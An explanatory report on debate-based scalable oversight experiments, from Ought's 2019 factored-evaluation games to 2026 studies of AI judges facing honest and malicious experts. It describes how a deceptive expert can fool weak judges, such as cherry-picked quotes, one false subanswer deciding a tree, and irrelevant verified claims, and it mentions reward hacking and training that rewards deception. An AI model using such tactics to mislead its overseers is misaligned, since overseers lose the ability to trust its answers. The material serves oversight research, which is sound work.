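# Can a judge pick the honest answer against a stronger malicious expert?

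## The question and the basic experiment

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one family of experiments, a judge chooses between answers from two experts who both know more about the question than the judge does. One expert is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to make the judge accept a wrong answer. In some versions people play all three parts, and in others AI models play one or more of them.

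Ought, a research non-profit, set up an early version with human participants, which its president and founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, presented in a 2019 talk. His example was Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The experts read a long Wikipedia article about the project. The judge, who did not read it, had to decide whether the project could have worked according to the article. One answer was that it would have failed because of fundamental problems with the approach. The other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The first answer is honest, but a person who has never heard of the project has little reason to prefer it.

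The judge can ask the experts questions. In the demonstration that Stuhlmüller gave, the questioning reaches an argument about the television programme *MythBusters*, whose presenters built a boat out of pykrete, which seems to suggest that the plan was sound. A further question is whether the presenters doubted that the method would work at scale. One expert answers with a quotation about pykrete being bulletproof. The other quotes a passage according to which the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. Choosing between the two quotations takes no knowledge of the rest of the article. (In Ought's design a new judge handles each of these subquestions.)

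The honest expert had to read the article and be "as accurate and honest as possible". The malicious expert had to "trick the human judge into choosing the wrong answer", but anyone who read the whole article had to be able to see clearly that the answer was wrong. Without that restriction, the malicious expert could defend a merely debatable answer, and nobody could say afterwards whether the judge had made a mistake. The malicious expert earned a reward for fooling the judge, but the honest expert earned none for winning. When the moderator asked about this, Stuhlmüller replied that rewarding the honest expert for winning was the way to do it in the long run, but that for the moment Ought relied on participants to do the right thing.

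In Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the judge's task is to work out from the experts' replies which answer is honest and select it. In similar experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues told the judges that exactly one of the two players was trying to be helpful and make true claims. Many papers call the experts the honest debater and the dishonest debater.

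### Why the judge's choice matters for training

Developers train many AI models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. In Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of his talk, Stuhlmüller asks the reader to imagine that one language model produced both answers about Habakkuk and that the judge's choice is the model's reward signal. If the judge picks the deceptive answer, the one about the military commanders, the model is trained to produce more answers of that kind, even if it had no prior aim to deceive.

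Barnes and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They also mention a machine-learning agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the two-dimensional video clip shown to the human evaluator. The two kinds of mistake a judge can make also have different consequences. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that a judge who endorses a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a judge who rejects a correct answer only withholds a reward.

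The problem gets harder as the work gets longer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many choices with several plausible options. It also involves rules that the task description leaves out, such as not calculating hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it hard to check the finished paper for this directly.

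In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, Paul Christiano had earlier described the underlying problem in terms of human experts who care about neither the user nor the truth. The user can influence them only by controlling their incentives. For example, the user could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask a second to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. Testing whether a user can get good decisions out of such experts doesn't require advanced AI.

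### Debate and consultancy

The best-known form of the arrangement comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems by having two agents compete before a human judge. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against each other, as programs for Go and chess have done.

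In the paper's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never sees a full list of the arguments for and against each place. The debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that when both agents choose their statements well, this path is evidence about the whole tree.

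Irving and colleagues hypothesize that optimal play in this game produces honest information far beyond what the judge could work out alone. The hypothesis rests on their central claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The rules are meant to favour the truth by letting an agent win if it exposes a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. A liar therefore has to keep every statement defensible, while the honest agent needs to find only one weak point and make the judge see it. OpenAI described the same intuition for a game in which the agents reveal single pixels of a hidden picture, saying that the picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

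This argument depends on the honest agent being able to find the flaw and the judge being willing to recognise it, and the rules can't guarantee either. Irving and colleagues worry that if a liar opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the refutation may use premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. They therefore treat the central claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

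In the proposal, nobody has to lie. The agents choose what to argue for and may both give the same answer, and the hope is that training produces two honest agents. For experiments, however, Irving and colleagues assign one participant to be honest and the other to lie, partly because people may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that AI agents would not be. Christiano, on Arbital, had a related concern that human experts may keep to the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would help, or may not be very good at deception. An explicit instruction to deceive addresses this reluctance better than it addresses a lack of skill. "Debate" below means this experimental format, in which two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge.

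Researchers test whether an opposing expert helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the format to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. The consultant usually has an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who guesses is right half the time, as in a debate between two answers. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, in which a person also evaluates one model's output without hearing an opponent.

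The comparison may make debate look better than it is, because a consultant who must defend an answer it would never have chosen may be a poorer guide than an ordinary AI model. Elasky and colleagues therefore use "open consultancy", in which the model writes its own answer and then argues for it.

### The claim in words and symbols

Ought wanted its experiments to show that judges dependably choose the honest answer, even when the malicious expert is highly skilled or the rules give that expert many advantages. In Irving and colleagues' more precise version of this condition, the honest agent must win against every liar. If it does, honesty is the optimal strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest.

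A strategy, in this context, is a complete rule for what an expert says in every situation the game can reach. The malicious expert's strategy includes the choice of the wrong answer as well as every later reply. Let p(h, m) be the probability that a given judge picks the honest answer when the honest expert follows strategy h and the malicious expert follows strategy m. The claim under test is then:

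**There is an h such that, for every m, p(h, m) ≥ 1 − e.**

Here e is the acceptable error rate, and how small it must be depends on the use. Barnes and colleagues note that if the judge prefers honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, the optimal strategy is honest, so an e just below one half would give the right incentive. Relying on an individual verdict requires a much smaller e. Their target was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, which corresponds to an e of 0.1.

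An experiment measures judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer against the opponents who actually took part. The claim is about worst-case accuracy, which is the judge's accuracy against the malicious strategy that lowers it most, whether or not anyone has found that strategy. For a fixed h, worst-case accuracy is the smallest value of p(h, m) over all m. Suppose a judge is right in 95 rounds out of 100 against five malicious players, but another way of arguing, which none of the five thought of, fools this judge every time. Judge accuracy is then 95% and worst-case accuracy is zero. No experiment can measure worst-case accuracy directly, because nobody can try every m.

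*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes the claim precise for yes-or-no questions. It fixes one honest program that argues for "yes" and another that argues for "no". Whatever program argues against the honest one, the judge must say "yes" with probability at least c when the correct answer is "yes", and with probability at most s when it is "no". The value of c must be above one half and s below it. In this report, e is the larger of 1 − c and s.

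Their definition also limits the honest programs' computing time, but not the dishonest ones'. Some limit is necessary because an h that no real expert could carry out would make the claim true but useless. The range of m can vary too. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold only against opponents with bounded time and a bounded number of queries, which is a weaker and perhaps more realistic requirement.

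### Why "there is an h" comes first

The order of the two phrases changes the meaning. When "there is an h" comes first, a single honest strategy has to work against every opponent. The reverse order is "for every m there is an h such that p(h, m) ≥ 1 − e", which lets the honest expert use a different strategy against each opponent, as if it knew the opponent's plan in advance.

A made-up case shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the experts in the Habakkuk round each submit one short text at the same time and cannot reply. The malicious expert can argue from the *MythBusters* boat or from the commanders' opposition. The honest expert has room to rebut only one of these arguments, and the judge picks the honest answer only if the honest expert rebuts the one the malicious expert made.

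| | Malicious expert uses the boat | Malicious expert uses the commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert rebuts the boat | 100% | 0% |
| Honest expert rebuts the commanders | 0% | 100% |

Each malicious argument always loses to one of the two honest texts, so the reversed statement holds for these two arguments. The original claim fails because each honest text always loses to one of the malicious arguments, which makes its worst-case accuracy zero. If the honest expert tosses a coin to choose between the two texts, worst-case accuracy rises to 50%, the same as guessing.

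Taking turns helps because a strategy can react to what the other side has already said, though not to what it will say later. If the experts heard everything and could work through every possible continuation, the two orders would give the same result, as they do in chess. Real experts and AI models cannot look that far ahead. Irving and colleagues observe that limited capacity can make a game with no hidden information behave like one with hidden information.

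Li and colleagues compare two sets of debate rules. Under the rules they propose, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning that it wins with overwhelming probability whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol guarantees only that each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. They call this a much weaker condition and argue that training AI models towards a dominant strategy is more stable in practice. An AI developer does not know in advance which deceptive strategy a model will learn. The earlier guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so dishonesty could still win on a small fraction of them, while the newer guarantee applies to each question separately.

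The order also means that if some m beats the honest expert's current strategy, only that strategy has failed. Another h might still succeed, so the claim is false only if every h has an m that defeats it. Barnes and colleagues say that a clearly stated problem showing why debate cannot work for a given class of questions would settle the matter for that class. They would also accept a question together with a dishonest strategy that reliably wins. To count as reliable, the strategy must beat even honest experts who know the trick and have had time to prepare for it.

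## How experiments make the judge weaker than the experts

To test the claim, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They must know the answers to count the judge's mistakes, and the experts' arguments would make no difference if the judge already knew them. Researchers call this approach sandwiching. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that the experimenter checks whether a format such as debate can raise non-experts to the level of experts, rather than trying to raise people above human level. If it can, that is some evidence that experts using the same format could judge work beyond their own ability.

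The capability gap is how much more the experts know or can work out than the judge. Experimenters have created it by hiding a text from the judge, limiting time or length, using a smaller AI model as the judge, and choosing questions that need specialist reasoning. These methods create different kinds of gap, and a format that works for one kind may fail for another.

### Hiding a text

In a hidden-text task, such as Ought's Habakkuk question, the experts see a whole text and the judge sees only quotes or a short extract. Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of reading questions about long texts. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues took science-fiction stories from QuALITY, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes). They kept only questions that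 every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, and paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. Two AI experts with access to the story argued for three rounds, and the judge read only their arguments.

This design changes only the judge's access to information. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking the necessary information but "otherwise as capable" as the experts. AI judges that saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% of the time, so they had not memorised the stories in training. A judge with the full text was right 92.5% of the time. Judges without the text were right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after consultancy.

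The design leaves out every other advantage an expert can have over a judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, expect the difference between people and far more capable AI systems to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so they argue that experiments should also use gaps in these abilities.

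### The verified-quote rule

A judge who cannot see the text cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one. Khan and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

1. An expert marks the words that it wants to present as a quotation.
2. A program searches the text for exactly those words.
3. If the program finds them, it labels the quotation as verified. Otherwise it labels it as unverified.
4. The judge sees the label and has instructions to trust only verified quotations.

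The experts can therefore choose quotes but not forge them. The program does not check whether a passage is relevant, whether the next sentence retracts it, or whether the expert interprets it correctly. The opposing expert has to point out such problems. In the Habakkuk demonstration, the quotation about bulletproof pykrete could pass such a check and still be irrelevant to whether the method would work at scale.

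The rule helps the honest expert because the experimenters chose questions on which careful readers of the whole text agree. The honest expert can quote the passages that led those readers to the right answer. The malicious expert has to find real sentences that seem to support the wrong answer out of context, and the honest expert can then quote the context. Without the rule, the malicious expert could invent a decisive sentence. The honest expert could only deny that it exists, and the judge would have to guess whom to believe.

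Much of the success of hidden-text debates may come from this rule. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges did better with the quotes alone than with the quotes and arguments together. Extra rounds did not help either. Exposing flaws in the opponent's case, which Irving and colleagues expected to favour the honest side, may therefore have contributed little on these questions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses QuALITY debates, argues instead that a judge who sees only the transcript has to decide by the quality of the arguments, so the result depends more on reasoning skill. The finding about quotes alone carries more weight than this expectation because it was measured, though only on one dataset.

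Many real questions have no source text to check quotes against. Matching words cannot show whether a step in a proof follows from the one before, whether a program has a security hole, or whether an experiment can distinguish between two explanations. Even where documents exist, the dispute may be about whether they are true. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn that a quote checker may be an unrealistic model of people supervising stronger AI systems.

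### When the judge can check only a few claims

A judge might instead be able to check only some claims. In an experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, the author tested this with three fictional worlds. An AI model wrote a page-long description of each world, and then 106 questions that required combining several facts from the descriptions. Because the worlds were invented, no judge could know the answers from training.

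Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The judge did not see the description, but could ask an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model, whether the text supported a particular assertion from the debate. The oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Judge accuracy changed with the number of questions allowed:

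| Judge | 0 questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model | 98.1% | 91.2% | 90.6% | 94.7% | 100% |
| 8B model | 81.4% | 78.6% | 73.9% | 77.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one or two questions than with none. The larger judge improved again with five and made no mistakes with twenty. The smaller judge did not regain its original accuracy within five questions.

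The author read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes. In some, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest expert, and the oracle wrongly rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, and the oracle answered "no". Wrongful rejections like this accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In other debates, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the malicious expert. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this expert had the better answer. This accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

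The experiment is small and has not been peer reviewed. Each figure for up to five questions comes from 318 debates, three for each question, but the figure for twenty comes from only 39. If the judge's true error rate were still the 5.3% seen with five questions, it would get all 39 debates right about one time in eight. The smaller judge's drop after one question amounts to nine debates, which could be chance. A judge who knew nothing about the worlds was right 98% of the time, which is also surprising. The malicious expert may have argued badly, or the judge may have recognised the correct answers from their wording. The experiment did not test judges who saw no debate, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

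A verified quote can also be irrelevant, since checking a statement does not show that the conclusion follows from it. A malicious expert that knew how the judge chose its questions could supply true statements for the judge to check.

### Limiting time or length

A time limit can make the judge weaker than the experts without hiding any information. A judge with two minutes for a forty-page report will know less about it than experts who have spent a day on it, even if all of them could understand every page. A length limit works similarly, and Ought used one of 650 characters in its experiments in judging by subquestions. Such limits control how much material the judge can take in, but they don't cover questions that the judge could not understand with any amount of time.

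Experimenters also limit how much the experts can write. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words in total, so that judges saw the same amount of text in debate and in consultancy. The limit also reduced AI judges' tendency to favour longer arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found this bias when they trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker AI judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic less room to explain its criticisms, even where more detail might have helped the judge.

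### Using a smaller model as the judge

When the judge is a smaller AI model, experimenters can run thousands of debates and adjust the gap in ability by swapping models. They can measure the gap by having each model solve the questions alone. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the debater solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, and the judge solved 12.5%. The gap was much smaller in a pairing on programming problems, where the debater solved 73.7% and the judge solved 65.2%.

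A smaller model is not always weaker at the task. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge model solved about 67% of the held-out problems when tested alone. The larger model started slightly below that level and overtook the judge during training.

Even a measured gap does not show which ability the judge lacks. A small model may miss a fact, fail to follow a long argument or make an error in logic. It may also be too weak to benefit from good arguments. An AI judge's mistakes may differ from a person's, so a format that corrects one kind may not correct the other.

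### Choosing specialist questions

Specialist questions come closest to the situation that motivates this research, because the judge can see everything and still not know the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. They divided each topic into ten subtopics and wrote a correct and an incorrect statement for each subtopic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements, and the judges were non-expert people or other AI models. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate, so the experimenters could separate the debate's effect from the judge's prior belief.

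However, not knowing a specialist topic is partly a lack of information. One of Carro and colleagues' topics is supersonic airliners, and a layperson who wrongly believes these never existed needs a fact rather than a difficult chain of reasoning.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses expert-level reasoning questions on which even leading models make mistakes. Two expert models answer each question independently, and the experiment keeps only the questions where they disagree. This removes the questions on which both experts make the same mistake. The disagreement is realistic because each model defends its own answer. But an expert on the wrong side is therefore mistaken rather than malicious, so the results provide little evidence about how a judge would handle deliberate deception.

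### Nine tasks compared: Kenton et al. (2024)

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared hidden-text tasks with tasks where nothing was hidden. Its models are now several generations old, so its results are history and not a guide to what current models can do. It used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and two possible answers per question:

- **Hidden text:** QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. In this version the experts also saw a specialist's explanation of the correct answer.
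- **Nothing hidden:** GPQA in its ordinary form, MMLU (questions from school and college subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics, with short programs as answers), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).
- **Images:** MMMU, college-level questions that combine text and pictures, which the judge could also see.

The experts were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. In debate, the model drafted four versions of each argument and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. The judge answered after three rounds of debate, after three rounds of consultancy, and alone. On the hidden-text tasks, the judge answered alone both with and without the text.

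Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. A harder test is to compare debate with the judge answering alone, without the hidden text. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the two formats were equally good, and the study used a threshold of 0.05.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone: hidden text | Debate against answering alone: nothing hidden |
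|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the text itself. Where nothing was hidden, Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the experts, so it was no weaker than they were. On the image questions, judges did not do significantly better or worse with debate than when answering alone.

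The study also had experts defend the answer they would choose themselves. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, a second expert had to oppose whatever the first one chose. Judges then spotted wrong choices much more often, although they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. This is probably a good trade for training, where approving a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

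One round worked about as well as three, and asking the judge to reason step by step either lowered its accuracy or had no significant effect.

Kenton and colleagues did not train the experts on the judge's decisions. The models had also been through training that rewards honesty, which may have made them bad at lying. The judges in this study may therefore have been much more accurate than they would be in the worst case.

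### What later work has added

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. For three of the five pairings of expert and judge, this score was 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with open consultancy. For the other two, debate made no difference.

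Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the pairings where debate failed, without a critic, judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking in 67–82% of cases. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, and the judges mostly summarised what they had been told. As with the oracle, outside help seems to have displaced the judge's own work. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they regard these two conditions for debate to help as a hypothesis.

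For AI judges on specialist science topics, Carro and colleagues again found mixed results. In one set of runs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models scored about 85% before the debate, so they already knew the subject fairly well.

### An information gap and a reasoning gap

In a hidden-text task, the judge lacks information but can use it once an expert supplies it, so the honest expert has to find the right passage and show it to the judge. When the judge is instead weaker at reasoning, the honest expert can show the judge exactly what is wrong and still lose, because the judge cannot tell that the objection is correct.

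A familiar false proof that 1 = 2 assumes that a = b and later divides both sides by a − b. The honest expert objects that a − b is zero and that nobody can divide by zero. The malicious expert may reply that dividing both sides by the same thing is always allowed. A judge who knows some algebra will see that the objection refutes the proof, but one who doesn't has no way to tell which expert is right about the rule. Quoting the proof would not help, because this judge can already see all of it.

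Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on PrOntoQA logic problems that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11, the mistake came directly from the judge's own faulty logic. The honest expert had often pointed out the flaw in the malicious expert's argument, but the judge didn't take it into account. Twelve debates are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that an expert can find a flaw without getting the judge to recognise it. Hidden-text tasks mostly test whether the expert can find the flaw.

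Some reasoning tasks also let the judge check claims directly. In Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, a critic could name an input on which the program would fail, and the judge could trace the program on that input. This may be why debate helped there. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that debate would also help with research plans or other work that nobody can test so directly.

To study a reasoning gap, researchers need to know where an argument goes wrong as well as which answer is right. A judge can reject a false proof for a bad reason, and a score based only on verdicts would count this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions for this purpose. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a mixed set of subjects including surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either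 confirmed that each solution is correct or marked its errors. AI models made some of the errors unprompted, and experts wrote others or had models insert them. The science set contains 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to GPQA questions.

Recchia and colleagues asked AI models to say whether a solution was flawed and to name the error. On the science set, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at saying whether a solution was flawed, but worse at naming the error. The hardest set consisted of arguments that reached the right verdict on a piece of code for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these, and human experts in 26%. Experts often disagreed with one another on this set, so part of the difficulty may come from the questions themselves.

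The paper's results can help an experimenter choose participants for a debate, although the paper includes no debates itself. The experimenter can pick a subject on which one model finds many more errors than another, make the weaker model the judge, and use the experts' notes as the truth. The experimenter can then check whether the honest expert names the real flaw and whether the judge rejects the solution because of it.

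Such tests have two limits. First, the errors may differ from those a malicious expert would choose, since it would look for flaws the judge is especially likely to miss. Second, as models improve, it becomes harder to find people who can say with confidence where the flaw is. The best models Recchia and colleagues tested already matched or beat the estimated performance of human experts on most of the datasets. On medical questions, the best model named 80% of the errors, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

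## Ought's experiments in judging by subquestions

A judge who can't assess a long argument may still be able to assess small pieces of it. In 2019, Ought tested this idea, which it called factored evaluation, with human participants. A judge compares two answers by asking subquestions, and other judges assess the answers to those subquestions in the same way, until the questions are simple enough to answer directly.

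In his talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller illustrated this with the decision whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert advises against surgery because of the risk of complications. Another recommends it because it will save more money and time over ten years than it takes. The patient can't tell whose advice is better. But suppose the patient asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. One expert answers "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and another "fraud, cancer risk". Anyone can read the posts and see which answer is right. Answers to simple questions like this help the patient answer harder ones, such as which factors to consider, and those answers help with the decision itself.

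Until March 2019, Ought used subquestions to produce answers. Participants split a task into easier tasks, delegated these, and combined the results. Ought then switched to using subquestions to judge answers, for several reasons. If experts can already produce good answers, nobody needs to reproduce their work piece by piece. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up any interesting task had also required extremely large trees of work, where a tree is a question together with its subquestions, their subquestions and so on. A verdict on two answers can also serve as a reward in training, whereas a worked example only demonstrates what the trainer wants.

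### The rules of the 2019 design

The experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. According to Ought, a round went as follows:

1. The honest and the malicious expert read the whole review.
2. A judge who has not read the review receives a root question, such as what the reviewer thinks of the album, and one answer from each expert.
3. The judge may read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so can never read the whole review.
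4. The judge may ask the experts up to six questions before choosing an answer.
5. Each question starts a new round. Both experts answer it, and a different judge decides between their answers under the same rules.
6. Eventually some judge has to choose without asking anything further, because otherwise the round would never end.

The experts could lie about anything except quotes and where they appeared in the text. The rule about position stopped an expert from presenting a sentence from the opening paragraph as the reviewer's final verdict.

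If each subquestion goes to a new judge, nobody needs to take in more than a small part of the material. If this worked, it could in principle cover a text or an argument of any length. But each new judge knows little about why the question matters, and may miss a distinction that the original question depends on.

### How one false subanswer can decide a round

The judge at the top learns about the review only through the experts, and so has to assume that the answers other judges have accepted are true. This can go wrong. In a made-up review, for example, the reviewer praises a band's early records at length and then calls the new album tired. The honest expert says the reviewer dislikes the album, and the malicious expert says the reviewer admires it.

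The first judge asks what the reviewer says about the songwriting. The honest expert answers that the reviewer finds it repetitive. The malicious expert answers that the reviewer finds it inventive, and supports this with a real quote about one of the early records. A second judge, who has to choose between these answers, asks which record the quote is about. A third judge mistakenly accepts the malicious expert's reply that it is about the new album. The second judge therefore accepts "inventive", and the first judge concludes that the reviewer admires the album. The malicious expert wins even though only the third judge made a mistake.

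The malicious expert can lie only where a judge seems likely to believe it and answer the remaining subquestions truthfully. Irving and colleagues expected the honest agent in a debate to have an advantage because it needs to find only one weak point in its opponent's argument. In a tree of subquestions, the malicious expert can have this advantage instead, because the honest expert has to win every subquestion on which the verdict depends. A careful judge can reduce this risk by asking several questions about the same point and comparing the answers, but this uses up the six questions allowed.

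### What Ought learned from play

Ought reported in 2019 that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reading questions.

Ought first ran the experiments as a game. It expected that with clear rules and feedback, participants would work out which questions to ask as they tried to win. Participants developed some useful habits, but many of their methods worked only for album reviews or exploited details of the rules. Ought wanted methods that would also work for open-ended questions, but its own employees found such methods hard to devise too. It concluded that a few people, ideally with a background in probability and logic, would have to concentrate on the problem.

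This makes the results harder to interpret. When a judge picks the wrong answer, the honest expert may have argued badly, the judge may have asked the wrong questions, or the matter may be impossible to settle with any set of short questions. Only the last would count against factored evaluation itself.

Participants and staff had developed four main questioning strategies by then. Erol Can Akbaba's "Claim Validation" splits each answer into claims, and the experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. In Liam Donovan's "Malicious Credences", the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it are likely to mislead, then asks for the evidence that would most help the judge decide. The malicious expert has no reason to give honest probabilities, so another judge must decide whose probabilities to believe.

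Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts which procedure the judge should use to choose between the answers, and then following it. But the malicious expert can propose a procedure that favours the wrong answer. The remaining strategy, which Saunders called "Factored Justification" and Mati Roy "Factored Explanation", requires a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format with main points and supporting points. Judges then check the two arguments. This prevents an expert from changing the argument in response to the judge's questions. Ought thought that none of the four strategies was sufficient on its own but that all contained promising ideas.

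### Trees that do not finish

Limiting each judge to six questions does little to keep the whole tree small. If the first judge asks six questions and each of the six new judges also asks six, there are 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions. One more level brings the total to 258.

One of Ought's trees reached 42 subquestions. It used 195 assignments by 22 participants and was still unfinished after more than two months, so nobody chose between the two original answers. Ought described this as an extreme example, but large trees were a general problem, and an unfinished tree provides no evidence about whether a strategy leads to the right answer.

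In response, Ought introduced a version of the game called "Most Interesting Branch". As in Irving and colleagues' debate, the experts explore only one path down the tree. They agree on the path and yield to each other's answers everywhere else. With three levels of questions, judges have to settle three subquestions instead of as many as 258.

The shortcut works if the experts disagree about only one thing at each level. If the malicious expert gives false answers to two subquestions, either of which would mislead the judge, the honest expert can contest only one. The honest expert also has to know which answer to contest, and this may be impossible in a long argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

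### How errors grow, and what voting can do

Ought found that participants, however skilled or well trained, occasionally misread a question or passage and chose the wrong answer by accident. Even rare mistakes of this kind matter when the tree of subquestions is large.

Suppose a tree has 42 judgements, all of them must be right for the honest answer to win, and each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The honest answer then wins with probability 0.9⁴², or about 1%. A judge who is right 90% of the time falls just short of the target that Barnes and colleagues set for a whole debate, but that accuracy is far too low when 42 judgements must all be right. The honest answer may win more often in real trees, because some subquestions turn out not to matter.

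Ought therefore began to look into what it called ensembling, in which several people do the same subtask and vote on the result. If five judges vote, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are. With an individual error rate of 10%, the probability of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. The probability that all 42 majority decisions are right is then 0.9914⁴² ≈ 0.70.

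| Judges voting on each step | Error rate per step | Chance that all 42 steps are right | Individual judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 42 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 30% | 126 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 70% | 210 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 96% | 378 |

On these assumptions, adding a modest number of judges makes a nearly useless tree fairly dependable. But the calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently. That may be roughly true when they misread because they are tired, but it isn't true when a passage is one that most readers misunderstand.

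If the average error rate is 10% because every step misleads one judge in ten, voting helps a great deal. If one step in ten misleads every judge and the rest mislead nobody, voting doesn't help, because all five judges make the same mistake. The actual pattern is probably somewhere between these two when nobody is choosing the steps, but a malicious expert will look for the step that misleads everyone.

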